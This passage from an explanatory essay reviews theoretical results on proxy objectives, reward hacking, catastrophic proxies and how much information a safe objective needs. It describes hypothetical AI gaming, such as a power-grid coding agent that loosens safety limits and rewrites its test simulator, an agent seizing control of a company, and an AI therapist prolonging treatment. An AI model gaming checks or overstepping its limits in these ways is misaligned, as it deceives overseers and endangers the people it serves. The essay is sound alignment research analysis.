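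Neth also gives a case where compactness fails. The budget is x + y ≤ 5, true utility is x + 2y and the proxy is y. The states (0, 2), (−10, 7) and (−100, 52) are all within the budget and all have a true utility of 4, so the set of acceptable states is unbounded. The agent does no harm here, because each unit of x it gives up allows one more unit of y, which is worth twice as much, and this rate of exchange never worsens. But this depends on the proxy. If the agent maximised x instead, it would give up a unit of y, worth 2, for each unit of x, worth 1, and a low enough floor for y would make the outcome arbitrarily bad.

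Neth's case lacks diminishing returns. The Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, lists conditions that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show are sufficient for compactness. Each additional unit of resources put into a feature must bring less utility than the last, with the gain eventually approaching zero. A unit of any feature must always require at least some fixed amount of resources. The resources each feature requires and the utility it brings must not depend on the levels of the others. The last requirement seems the least realistic, since health, for example, affects how much people can enjoy almost everything else. But these conditions are not necessary. In the example with happiness and beauty, the resources needed for a unit of beauty approach zero as beauty falls. This violates the second condition, but the example still satisfies compactness.

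### Neth's objections

Neth argues that compactness is a poor explanation of proxy failure, which is when maximising a proxy eventually lowers true utility. One objection is that compactness is too weak. It holds in the example with happiness and beauty whatever the floors are, but with floors of 0, an agent that starts from (2, 2) ends with slightly higher true utility. The agent would have sacrificed more beauty if any had been left.

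Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell state in their theorem that the floor has to be low enough. They are less careful in their introduction, where they write that under the right conditions optimising any fixed incomplete proxy eventually makes people "arbitrarily worse off", without mentioning floors. Whether real floors are low enough depends on how bad life is at the floor, and we learn little about that from the number itself. For example, nobody can sleep for less than zero hours a night, but getting no sleep at all is enough to kill people.

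Neth also objects that compactness is too strong an assumption, because it can't hold if there is any limit to how bad things can get. Suppose no state is worse than −50. Then every feasible state is worth at least −50, including those where some feature is arbitrarily low, so the set of such states is unbounded and therefore not compact. Yet a proxy can do harm even when the harm has a limit.

Neth passes x + y through an S-shaped function that squeezes every value into the range between 0 and 1. The new function ranks all the states as before, and the proxy maximiser still ends up in the same place, but compactness no longer holds. Since neither the agent's behaviour nor people's preferences between states have changed, it seems to me that compactness can't be what makes the proxy fail.

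Neth proposes two other conditions:

- Minimal Balance: in every possible state that maximises true utility, at least one omitted feature is above its floor.
- Actual Balance: some omitted feature is above its floor at the start, and every possible state with that feature at its floor is worse than the start.

A proxy maximiser ends in a state where every feature the proxy omits is at its minimum. If Minimal Balance holds, this state cannot be the best possible one. If Actual Balance holds, it leaves people worse off than if the maximiser had done nothing. Both conditions can hold even when utilities have a lower limit, because Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best, and Actual Balance only on how states rank against the starting state.

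With both floors at 0, the best state in the example is about (3.32, 3.32), which has a true utility of 6.64. Minimal Balance holds because this state includes some beauty. The agent ends at about (4.25, 0), with a true utility of 4.25. Neth calls the difference in true utility between these two states the ideal proxy loss, which is 2.40 here.

The actual proxy loss is the true utility of the starting state minus that of the final state. From (3, 3), where true utility is 6, the agent causes a loss of 1.75. Actual Balance holds there because no possible state without beauty is worth more than 4.25. From (2, 2), where true utility is 4, Actual Balance fails and the actual loss is −0.25, a small gain.

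The gain from (2, 2) comes entirely from unused resources. That state uses only 8 of the 20 units in the budget, and the agent uses the other 12. If the starting state had used all 20, true utility would already have been at least 4.25, and the agent could not have improved on it. In this example, then, a bad proxy can help people only if they start with unused resources.

Assuming Actual Balance comes close to assuming that the agent will do harm, since we already know that the agent will drive a feature to its minimum, and Actual Balance means that every such state is worse than the present one. Even so, it replaces a vague worry with a question people can answer about a particular case, which is whether any amount of what the proxy counts would make up for having the least possible amount of the omitted feature. For Midas and food, the answer is clearly no. Neth gives the example of a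 university department that maximises its number of publications. The department might do well to accept slightly less significant papers in exchange for more of them, but no number of papers with minimal significance would be as good as what it has now.

Neth thinks Actual Balance is plausible for the world in general, because the world is already somewhat well-rounded. This argument is more convincing when the proxy omits something essential or when people have a lot to lose. Someone who starts with very little might reasonably take the gamble.

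### Nothing about speed

All of these results describe the state the agent eventually reaches. They don't establish how long it takes to get there, and Neth notes that working this out requires further assumptions about how the agent optimises. The agent might take centuries to reach the harmful range, or outside events might keep it from ever gaining enough control. The results also assume that the proxy stays fixed, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that changing it along the way can help.

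In the website example, if the agent takes the most favourable route, true utility is still 16 when the proxy reaches 14, which is 99% of its maximum. The firm is then no worse off than it was at the start, so all of the net harm comes in the last 1% of the proxy score.

But the agent in the model doesn't have to take that route. It could begin by cutting diversity and well-being to zero while raising revenue by a tiny amount. True utility would fall from 16 to about 4 almost immediately, then climb to 14.1 as the agent spent the freed resources on revenue and engagement. The proxy would rise the whole time. Someone who started watching after the initial fall would see the proxy and true utility rise together, and might well conclude that the proxy was good.

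## How close to human values must a proxy be?

The theorems about omitted features cover agents that give some part of true utility no weight at all. Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009) is the best-known argument that a more accurate proxy need not do proportionately less harm, so getting 99% of human values right may not lead to anything like 99% of a good future. According to the essay, any future that isn't shaped by goals inherited in detail from human morality "will contain almost nothing of worth".

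Yudkowsky would welcome a future of strange beings with pleasures and projects that we couldn't follow, but he fears a dull one. A mind that had nearly all human values but lacked boredom might find one excellent experience and replay it forever. A mind that valued pleasant feelings, but not whether they were about anything real, would feel that it was making discoveries and helping friends without doing either. And a mind that didn't value conscious experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky isn't sure this is possible.

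Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent mind need not have anything like boredom. An expected-utility maximiser has a reason to try new things only while it might find something better, and after that it would repeat the best option it had found. On this view, the human wish for novelty for its own sake is an accident of our evolution.

The essay claims that more than one kind of single error would be fatal, not that every error would be. Its three examples are all subset proxies, and each omits something that nothing else can replace. They don't show what would happen with a proxy that included everything but was slightly inaccurate, which is the case Cross and colleagues study.

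### How a bad proxy can pass a test

In this model, researchers train an agent and check whether its utility function is close enough to true utility. If it is, they deploy the agent and never correct it again, while its power grows without limit.

Cross and colleagues define an optimiser as a rule for changing the probabilities of states of the world, given a score function to maximise and a number k for optimising power. Every state starts with some chance of happening. At k = 0 the probabilities stay the same. As k rises, the average score never falls, and as k goes to infinity, almost all the probability moves to states with scores near the maximum. The Boltzmann optimiser, for example, makes each state's probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(k × score), as in Gans's example with k equal to 1/λ.

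A proxy is catastrophic if maximising it drives average true utility towards its lowest possible value as k goes to infinity, whatever the starting probabilities and whichever optimiser the agent uses. It is η-catastrophic if, under the same conditions, average true utility is only guaranteed to end up at or below some number η. These definitions are demanding because they exclude proxies that lead to disaster under some optimisers but not others.

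In the simplest setting, the world has finitely many states, all utilities lie between 0 and 1, and the test limits the share of states on which the proxy may be wrong. Cross and colleagues give the example of an agent that controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach. Each train can go straight or turn, and they crash if both turn.

| What the trains do | True utility | Proxy |
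|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The proxy is right about three of the four states, but a strong enough optimiser will almost certainly cause a crash. The problem may not show under weaker optimisation. Suppose a crash has a starting probability of 1 in 1,000 and the other three states are equally likely. With a Boltzmann optimiser, average true utility starts at 0.67 and rises to 0.87 at k = 10. It then falls to 0.62 at k = 50 and 0.01 at k = 100.

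Cross and colleagues prove that if no state has a true utility of 1, a catastrophic proxy can pass any test that allows even one error. Their proof, like the table, gives the worst state a score of 1. A junction with 20 switches would have about a million configurations, and one error among them would still be enough to make the proxy catastrophic.

The result is less bleak if people regard some states as perfect. A perfect state is at the top of the scale, so a proxy that scores it correctly can't rank anything above it, and at least one optimiser will choose it. A catastrophic proxy must therefore score every perfect state incorrectly and, if true utility takes at least three different values, one other state as well.

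However, a proxy that isn't catastrophic in this sense can still be dangerous. If sending both trains straight had a true utility and proxy score of 1 each, the proxy would rank it equal to a crash. Starting from equal probabilities, a Boltzmann optimiser would end up causing a crash half the time.

### A spike at the worst state

Most things people care about vary continuously, so the next setting treats a state as a point in an n-dimensional box. The dimensions might be the coordinates of a fixed number of atoms. Utility functions are continuous and take values from 0 to 1. The test samples states at random, and a proxy passes if its error exceeds a tolerance α with probability less than β.

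Cross and colleagues prove that however small α and β are, and whatever true utility is, some catastrophic proxy passes. To build one, they start with true utility and flatten its highest and lowest parts by at most half the tolerance α, so that it no longer reaches 0 or 1. Then they add a thin spike that rises to 1 at the worst state, which gives that state the highest score of all. They add a second spike elsewhere that goes down to 0, so that the function still covers the whole range. The spikes can be made thin enough that the chance of sampling a state inside them is less than β.

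In a world with many dimensions, random checks can miss a spike even if it isn't very thin. If there are ten dimensions, each running from 0 to 1, a spike with a radius of 0.1 takes up about one four-billionth of the space. Researchers who checked a million random states would have about a 1 in 4,000 chance of finding it.

They could also check the proxy at the worst state, if they knew which state that was. Maximising a proxy that was right about that state couldn't bring true utility all the way to 0. But the proxy could still spike right next to the worst state, and maximising it would then bring true utility as close to 0 as you like.

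In a companion post, *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic* (2026), Cross notes that a stricter guarantee, which limits the error at every state, would rule out the worst proxies. If a proxy is never wrong by more than 0.05, it may overrate its top-ranked state by 0.05 and underrate the best state by 0.05, so an agent that maximises it loses at most 0.1 of true utility. An average error of 0.05 would not guarantee this limit. But Cross doubts that anyone could guarantee accuracy at every state, because a change in one tiny region is enough to break the guarantee.

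### The right features in the wrong proportions

Suppose instead that training guarantees a tradeoff proxy, one that rises with every feature people care about. Cross and colleagues imagine an agent that runs a restaurant and cares about how many meals it serves and how satisfied its customers are. With a fixed budget, better ingredients mean fewer meals.

Maximising such a proxy always leads to the frontier, the set of states where no feature can rise without another falling, but the agent may choose the wrong point on it. If the features are bounded, an η-catastrophic tradeoff proxy exists exactly when some point on the frontier has a true utility of η or less. For the restaurant, the frontier includes the point where the agent serves as many meals as possible and satisfaction is zero.

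Suppose meals (m) and satisfaction (s) each range from 0 to 10, the sum of their squares is at most 100, and true utility is m + s.

| Proxy | Meals | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| m + s | 7.07 | 7.07 | 14.1 |
| 2m + s | 8.94 | 4.47 | 13.4 |
| 10m + s | 9.95 | 1.00 | 10.9 |
| m + s²/40 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Doubling the weight on meals reduces true utility by only about 5%. The last proxy rises with satisfaction but gives almost no weight to small amounts of it, so it reduces true utility as much as a proxy that ignores satisfaction completely. Even this loss is only 29%, but that figure assumes true utility is m + s. If the owners thought a large number of inedible meals was worthless, true utility in the last row would be close to 0.

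How much harm a tradeoff proxy can do also depends on which states are possible. If one state were the best in every feature, it would be the only state on the frontier, and no tradeoff proxy could do any harm. Tradeoff proxies can be fully catastrophic only if, for some state on the frontier, no other state is worse in every feature. Cross and colleagues consider both cases unnatural.

### When are two rewards safe to swap?

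These theorems are about the end result of optimisation. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, set the higher standard that improving an agent's proxy score should never lower its true reward. They study reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries to increase its expected total reward by learning a policy, a rule for choosing actions in each situation. Two reward functions are hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, with no tie under either function.

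Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each of which is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because it sometimes ranks a better policy equal to a worse one but never below it.

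This changes if the robot can randomise its actions. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the bedroom half the time. The proxy assigns them values of 1 and 0.5, but their true values are 1 and 1.5, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions unhackable if no change of policy can raise expected reward under one while lowering it under the other. Leaving aside reward functions that give every policy the same expected reward, they prove that two reward functions are unhackable in a finite environment only if they rank all policies identically, provided the agent can choose any policy, including random ones. This is because expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state. Unless the two functions agree on the whole ranking, some small change in those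 frequencies will raise one total and lower the other.

Restricting the agent to near-optimal policies, or to policies that are nearly but not fully deterministic, doesn't help, because both sets still leave room for small changes in every direction. But if the agent has only finitely many policies to choose from, and they don't all behave identically, every reward function has at least one non-trivial, unhackable partner that ranks the policies differently. This includes the case where an agent in a finite environment can use any deterministic policy. The paper therefore does not prove that safe proxies never exist.

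The definition is also very strict, because it counts reversals too small to matter and pairs of policies in which training would never find the better one. Skalse and colleagues point out that an agent learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change along the way, so it hardly matters that its reward ranks solving climate change below clean plates. They stress that a hackable proxy doesn't guarantee reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on a reward but fails at what the reward was meant to encourage.

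Laidlaw and colleagues, in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), call this standard too restrictive. Their alternative, as *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) explains, starts from a reference policy and requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward. The proxy is hackable if maximising it gives a lower true reward than the reference policy does. Gans's reward seems to fit this definition, since it correlated well with acceptability before training, but maximising it left the model worse than the untrained one.

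### How likely is a catastrophic proxy?

Cross and colleagues prove that catastrophic proxies can pass their tests, but they acknowledge that they haven't proved that training is likely to produce one. They describe their spiked proxy as "not particularly natural", and they expect that the most natural proxies to pass a strict test would be well aligned with human values.

To calculate the probability of a catastrophe, we would need to know how likely training is to produce each possible utility function. One suggestion is to assume that simpler functions are more likely, but a function's simplicity depends on the programming language used to describe it. Cross reports that the choice of language can make the probability of catastrophe as large or as small as you like.

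The size of the errors also matters a great deal. Suppose there are a million states and the best has a true utility of 0.9. The proxy gives 1 in every 10,000 states a random score between 0 and 1, and scores the rest correctly. That makes 100 wrong scores, of which about ten are above 0.9. An agent that maximises the proxy will almost certainly pick one of these ten states, so although the proxy is 99.99% accurate, the result is on average no better than a state chosen at random. But if none of the 100 errors exceeded 0.05, the agent would lose at most 0.1 of true utility.

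In *But exactly how complex and fragile* (2019), Katja Grace argues that learned values would have milder errors than the ones in Yudkowsky's examples. Grace compares forgetting to include consciousness in a description of human values to forgetting nostrils in a description of a face. A person writing the description by hand might leave them out, but a machine-learning system that has seen many faces usually produces a close but imperfect likeness. Grace expects the same of values learned from examples, and adds that small errors matter less if people can keep correcting the system.

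A commenter replied that any maximiser would find and exploit bugs in its model of human morality. The comparison with faces doesn't rule this out. An image generator that produces realistic faces is designed to produce typical ones, whereas a maximiser would search for the image its model scored as most face-like. The comparison would be more reassuring if that image also looked like a face.

### Rewarding the means as well as the end

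*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studies a dangerous error that common reward-learning methods are likely to make, which is to mistake a means for an end. Suppose Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like the taste, or she may hate it and want to be healthy. If an AI assistant wrongly assumes that she likes the taste, it will serve more vegetables when it should look for a healthier ice cream.

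This seems like a harmless mistake, since the assistant would at least be encouraging something useful. Marklund and colleagues give an example in which it is as harmful as possible. An agent moves between three states:

- In the common state, it earns 0 per step. If it tries to leave, it succeeds with a small probability, which I'll set at 1 in 100.
- In the middle state, which is only a means to the goal, it earns −1 per step. It can stay there or move on to the goal.
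- At the goal, it earns a large reward, here 20, and then has to return to the common state.

The best policy is to keep moving. One trip around takes 102 steps on average, 100 of them in the common state, and earns 20 − 1 = 19. Suppose a proxy gives the correct rewards for the common state and the goal but gives the middle state a reward of 1, a twentieth of the goal's reward.

| Policy | True reward per step | Proxy reward per step |
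|---|---|---|
| Keep moving | 19/102 = 0.19 | 21/102 = 0.21 |
| Stay in the middle state | −1 | 1 |

An agent that maximises the proxy goes to the middle state and stays there forever, which gives the lowest possible average true reward. Any proxy reward above about 0.2 for the middle state would have the same effect.

The result depends on how hard it is to get back to the goal. If the agent could leave the common state one time in ten, a trip would take only 12 steps. Moving would then earn it 21/12 = 1.75 per step on the proxy, so the same proxy would be harmless.

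The proxy's only error is 2 points, on a scale that runs from −1 to 20. An error of that size can lower true reward by at most 4 points per step, by the earlier argument about accuracy at every state. This bound holds here but is useless, because even the best policy earns only 0.19 per step. A proxy therefore has to be accurate relative to the differences in reward between the policies an agent can follow, which may be much smaller than the differences between states.

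Marklund and colleagues describe such proxies as a mixture of a state's reward and its value, meaning the amount of reward it leads to later. They prove that in this example, any share of value in the mixture, however small, will make the agent stay in the middle state if the goal's reward is large enough and the chance of leaving the common state is small enough. With a reward of 20 and a chance of 1 in 100, a share of about 6% is enough.

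The standard way to learn a reward in RLHF assumes that people compare short sequences of behaviour by the rewards within them. In practice, people also consider where the behaviour is leading. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps by the value of the state they lead to, then with unlimited data covering all the states, the learned reward is that value plus a constant. With longer sequences, it is a mixture of reward and value.

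There is some evidence that this happens. In a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues, an agent learned to play the video game Montezuma's Revenge using a reward based on human feedback. To finish the level, it had to climb a ladder on the way to a key, but it stayed at the top of the ladder. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, contrasts this with chess, where a designer can give 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every other position. A player who follows that reward protects the queen only when doing so helps to win.

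Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. Human therapists often ask patients to resist a compulsion for about a minute, then for longer and longer. If the learned reward treats each short success as good in itself, the AI might keep asking for short ones, since a cured patient would stop coming. Marklund and colleagues concede that a well-meaning company would notice and fix this, but there might then be another intermediate step the AI could repeat.

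Their theorem about small shares of value covers only the three-state example, and they think their exact definition of a mixture is too restrictive for real settings. Rewarding progress can also be safe. They cite a 1999 method by Andrew Ng and colleagues that adds such rewards without changing which policies are preferred. It adds reward when the agent's situation becomes more promising and subtracts reward when it becomes less promising, so the agent gains nothing by going back and forth.

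### Would another person's values be close enough?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith objects in *An even deeper atheism* (2024) that if small differences in values are so dangerous, differences between people's values should be dangerous too. The usual argument for fragility relies on extremal Goodhart. If two utility functions agree about familiar situations, an agent that maximises one may still produce a result no better than random by the standards of the other. This argument does not require the agent to be an AI.

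Some of Carlsmith's friends would be happy with a future that repeated the best experiences forever, or one in which people had wonderful experiences inside a simulation. If they still thought so after careful reflection, their ideal futures would be almost worthless by Yudkowsky's standards. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians, who care only about preventing suffering, might prefer it empty. Even two classical utilitarians might define the best kind of pleasure slightly differently, and Yudkowsky has written that value falls off rapidly as an exact definition of happiness changes.

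One reply is that people would agree on values if they thought for long enough. Carlsmith calls this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Without it, each person would have reason to trust only themselves with the future, and perhaps not even themselves after a book slightly changed their values.

Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion and thinks many people would create futures far better than one full of paperclips. If he is right, either people's values are much closer than they look or the argument for fragility is too strong as stated.

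The proxy results suggest that some disagreements are much worse than others. If two people care about all the same things but in different proportions, each one's utility function is a tradeoff proxy for the other's. In the restaurant example, doubling the weight on one feature caused a loss of only 5%. But if one person gives no weight to something the other considers essential, such as contact with reality, the first person's utility function is a subset proxy for the other's. Maximising it could reduce the essential thing to its minimum.

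Carlsmith argues that much of the danger depends on assuming that a single agent gains complete control and then optimises as hard as it can. People have never shared one utility function, and they live together partly because laws, incentives and the power of others prevent anyone from gaining that much control. But dividing power among many AI systems would not be enough if none of them cared about anything people value. Carlsmith imagines a world of staple-maximisers and thumb-tack-maximisers that fight and trade with each other, and asks whether humans would still end up dead.

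## How much information would a safe objective need?

Cross and colleagues proved that catastrophic proxies can pass strict tests, but they did not show how much information a designer would have to give an agent to make it safe. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a lower limit on this amount in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They conclude that a sufficiently capable agent maximising almost any fixed objective about outcomes will cause a catastrophe, because a safe objective would have to contain more information than anyone could supply.

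Their argument is about objectives that score outcomes, which they call consequentialist. Deontological objectives score the agent's actions directly, as when developers train a system to imitate what people do. Scoring outcomes is attractive because it lets designers reward an agent for results they don't know how to achieve, such as curing cancer. But the agent is then free to use methods the designers never considered.

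An objective that scores actions can be safe even if it contains very little information. "Do nothing" is a short instruction, and an agent that follows it is usually harmless, though it is also useless. A consequentialist objective can't reward inaction itself, because it gives an outcome the same score however the agent brought it about.

### Random actions and random goals

To define a catastrophe, Marklund and colleagues compare two agents that know nothing about what people want. The first follows an uninformed policy, which is also chosen without any knowledge of the environment. Their example is a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network, which will probably fall over and lie there. The second understands the environment very well but maximises an uninformed reward function, such as a random network that turns camera images into scores. A superintelligent robot with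 this goal would do all it could to produce the highest-scoring images, which might look nothing like the world we know.

Suppose a robot has 1,000 policies, and 900 of them leave it lying on the floor, which has a true utility of 0.5. The other 100 each lead to a different outcome. One of these outcomes is useful and worth 1, and the other 99 are disasters worth 0. A policy picked at random has an expected utility of about 0.45, because most policies leave the robot on the floor. But a random reward function is equally likely to give any of the 101 outcomes the top score, and 99 of them are disasters. A robot that can reach every outcome and maximises such a function therefore has an expected true utility of only 1.5/101, or about 0.015.

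Marklund and colleagues call the value of the best uninformed policy the contemporary value, because they think of it as the designer's position before any AI is operating. The primordial value is what an agent achieves by competently maximising the best uninformed reward function. Performance is catastrophic if average true utility falls below a safety threshold between these two values. An agent that wanted to hurt people could do much worse than the primordial value, but the paper is about agents that do harm as a by-product.

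Marklund and colleagues' main example is a coding agent that maintains the software for a power grid. If the agent does nothing, the utility company is no worse off. Random actions would probably cause only minor problems, since it takes some competence even to write a code change that the company accepts. Suppose instead that the agent competently maximises a proxy that rewards having fewer outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits to reduce outages and rewrites the simulator so that the code still passes, which puts the grid at risk of a catastrophic blackout. Marklund and colleagues accept that the company could rule out this trick once it knew about it, but they think there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

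The same team has since replaced both baselines in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026). Random actions aren't harmless in every environment, and the value of pursuing an unrelated goal depends on what the agent would probably achieve, which isn't obvious. The new upper baseline is the value if nobody deploys the agent. The new lower baseline, orthogonal value, is the value of a future that has nothing to do with human preferences. That future is formally defined as the one with the shortest description as a computer program.

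They illustrate this with Minecraft, a game in which players build things out of blocks. A very short program can describe a world of random blocks or empty air, but a good city presumably needs a longer one. Someone who had spent years building a city would regard either world as a catastrophe, though both are better than the worst case. For a designer with a phobia of spiders, the worst case might be a city where every building looks like a giant spider.

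The new lower baseline makes little difference to the theorem because, under its assumptions, any outcome chosen without regard to human preferences has the same expected utility.

### Mutual information and KL divergence

Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose each of eight cakes is equally likely to be someone's favourite. Identifying the favourite takes 3 bits, because three yes-or-no answers can pick out one of eight. An assistant who learns only that the favourite is one of the four chocolate cakes has gained 1 bit.

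The mutual information between a proxy and true utility measures how much the proxy reveals about true utility. It has little to do with the size of the file that stores the proxy. For example, a network with a billion random parameters takes up gigabytes but has zero mutual information with anyone's preferences.

Suppose the designer sends the agent a message of fixed length, such as a program or a set of human comparisons, and the agent builds its proxy from that message alone. Marklund and colleagues show that the message's length in bits must be at least the mutual information between the proxy and true utility. But a proxy with enough information can still be unsafe. For example, true utility multiplied by −1 contains all the information about what people want, but an agent that maximised it would minimise true utility.

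KL divergence, the penalty in Gans's example, compares two probability distributions. For an event that has probability p under one distribution and q under the other, it is, in bits:

KL(p, q) = p × log₂(p / q) + (1 − p) × log₂((1 − p) / (1 − q))

If a coin lands heads half the time but someone thinks it does so only 1% of the time, each head is 50 times as likely as they believe, which counts as 5.64 bits of evidence against their belief. Each tail is about half as likely as they believe, which counts as 0.99 bits in its favour. On average, each toss provides 2.33 bits of evidence against the belief, and this is KL(0.5, 0.01). The order of the arguments matters, since KL(0.01, 0.5) is only 0.92. Mutual information is the average KL divergence between what someone believes after learning something and what they believed before.

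### A list of fallback outcomes

Marklund and colleagues prove that if the agent's average true utility reaches the safety threshold, then:

mutual information ≥ KL(threshold, baseline term) / largest expected attainability

The baseline term is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the true utility obtained by maximising an uninformed reward. For the robot with 1,000 policies, it is about 0.07. The expected attainability of an outcome is the chance that a capable agent could bring about exactly that outcome, averaged over the environments it might be in. The formula uses the highest expected attainability of any outcome.

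The theorem depends on three main assumptions:

- The designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about its environment, and puts no information about the environment into it beyond what true utility itself reveals.
- What people value reveals nothing about what the agent is able to bring about.
- The true utilities of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, so learning about one outcome reveals nothing about any other.

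The KL factor is roughly the information needed to pick out one good outcome. But that outcome may be impossible, so the proxy also needs to rank a good fallback above the bad outcomes, and another after that. If each outcome has a 1 in a million chance of being attainable, the agent will go through about a million on average before it finds one it can bring about.

Marklund and colleagues prove a simple version in which every outcome is either good or bad. Suppose 1% of outcomes are good, and each outcome gets one of a million labels at random. The environment then makes one label attainable, and the agent takes the outcome with that label that scores highest on the proxy. The designer doesn't know which label will be attainable, so the highest-scoring outcome needs to be good under every label. An outcome chosen without information about which outcomes are good would be good 1% of the time.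 Raising that to 50% takes at least 2.33 bits for each label, which is KL(0.5, 0.01). Information about one label doesn't help with the others, so the proxy needs at least 2.33 million bits in total.

### A photograph or a billion terabytes

This is only 0.29 megabytes, less than a typical phone photo. (If the message can vary in length, it might be about 23 bits shorter on average.) The claim that the requirement is prohibitive therefore depends on much more extreme numbers.

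| Threshold | Baseline term | Largest attainability | Information needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 in a million | 0.29 megabytes |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1 in a million | 0.81 megabytes |
| 0.5 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in a million | 2.4 megabytes |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 in a trillion | 0.29 terabytes |

Making the baseline term ten billion times smaller multiplies the information requirement by only about eight, because the KL factor grows logarithmically as that term shrinks. The requirement depends far more on attainability, becoming a million times larger if attainability is a million times smaller.

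For the power grid, an outcome is the complete future record of prompts, data and logs. Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that the list of fallbacks might need millions or billions of outcomes. The whole list could then take as much as a billion terabytes. These figures are illustrative and aren't estimated from any real grid.

The figure of terabytes per outcome is doubtful. The KL factor measures the information needed to pick out some good outcome, which can be much less than it takes to write one out in full. If one possible record in a million were good, picking out a good one would take about 20 bits, however long the records were. Picking one out would take a terabyte only if about 1 in 2 to the power of 8 trillion records were good. The proportion might be that small if most of the records were gibberish, but no grid could produce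 those records, and an agent that understands grids doesn't need its proxy to rule them out.

Even 2.3 million bits could be a lot to get from people. A comparison between two answers provides at most 1 bit, and Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, shows that it can provide far less when the difference is hard to notice. If judges pick the better answer 90% of the time, each comparison provides about half a bit. If they pick it 55% of the time, it provides 0.007 bits, and 2.3 million bits would take at least 320 million comparisons. Xing also proves that when judges split evenly, their choices alone can't show whether the two answers are equally good or the judges missed something important. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (2025) models human feedback as a channel with limited capacity, and finds that collecting more data can't reduce the error below a certain level unless the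 capacity also increases.

### When similar outcomes have similar value

The assumption that the utilities of different outcomes are independent is the least realistic part of the theorem. Under it, someone who learned that a clean floor was good would learn nothing about whether the same floor was good with a chair moved slightly to the left. A designer would have to supply a separate fact about every outcome, so the total information needed can be enormous.

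A safe proxy also never needs more information than true utility contains, because an exact copy of true utility would always be safe. One person's preferences have to fit in a brain, which has roughly 100 trillion synapses. A requirement of a billion terabytes would be about 80 million bits per synapse. If a model implies a requirement that large, it has probably left out most of what makes human preferences predictable.

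Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second theorem that allows some generalisation. They sort outcomes into groups that the agent knows in advance. All outcomes in a group have the same true utility, and utilities are independent across groups. The bound is the same as before, except that it uses the attainability of the most easily reached group instead of the most easily reached single outcome.

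They argue that grouping similar outcomes will not help much, because similar outcomes should be about equally attainable. In their calculation, whenever the agent can reach one outcome in a group, it can reach all the others. A group is then no easier to reach than any of its members, and the number of fallbacks stays in the millions or billions.

But outcomes that are equally attainable on average can be attainable in different environments. Suppose the day's weather follows one of a million equally likely patterns, and each pattern leaves its own traces in the grid's logs. Any one log then has at most a 1 in a million chance of being attainable. But if a competent operator can prevent a blackout in any weather, the group of logs with no blackout is always attainable. With a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline term of 0.01, the bound falls from 2.3 million bits to 2.3 bits.

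This example, by contrast, underestimates the information needed. It treats all outcomes without a blackout as equally good, but they include futures in which the agent prevented blackouts by seizing control of the company. Groups of equally good outcomes would be smaller and harder to reach. The amount of information needed depends on how finely outcomes have to be divided and how much the agent already knows about the divisions, and the theorem doesn't determine either.

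Prior knowledge also makes a large difference in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025), which models a person and an AI exchanging messages until they roughly agree on the expected value of some quantity. If they start with the same prior beliefs, the number of messages needn't depend on the number of possible states of the world, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed earlier. Without shared priors, the number of messages in Nayebi's main guarantee grows in proportion to the number of states. Adding 20 two-position switches to a railway junction would multiply both numbers by about a million.

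Language models learn much about human preferences from text that people wrote for other reasons. Thirty trillion tokens (words or parts of words), a plausible amount of training text for a large model, take up roughly 100 terabytes. Only a small part of this text is about what people value, but that part could easily contain 0.29 megabytes of relevant information, though not a million terabytes. The text also describes the environment, which the theorem doesn't allow the designer's message to do.

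The theorem shows why an objective might need to contain a lot of information, but it doesn't show that the amount is unattainable. The abstract extends the results to any objective that modern industrial AI development produces, which goes well beyond what the paper proves.

### Goldilocks' law

Marklund and colleagues also prove that a poor proxy can be useful if the agent is not too capable, a result they call Goldilocks' law. The agent starts by giving equal probability to every policy that looks best to someone who knows nothing. It then optimises under the same kind of KL penalty as in Gans's example, so each policy's probability is proportional to exp(pressure × proxy score).

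Suppose the robot with 1,000 policies has a proxy that gives 1 to the useful outcome, 0 to lying on the floor and −1 to 98 of the 99 disasters. The proxy mistakenly gives 1.2 to the remaining disaster.

| Optimisation pressure | Average true utility |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.12 |
| Unlimited | 0 |

At first, the robot gains by avoiding the 98 disasters that the proxy scores correctly. Under stronger optimisation pressure, it concentrates on the one disaster that the proxy overrates.

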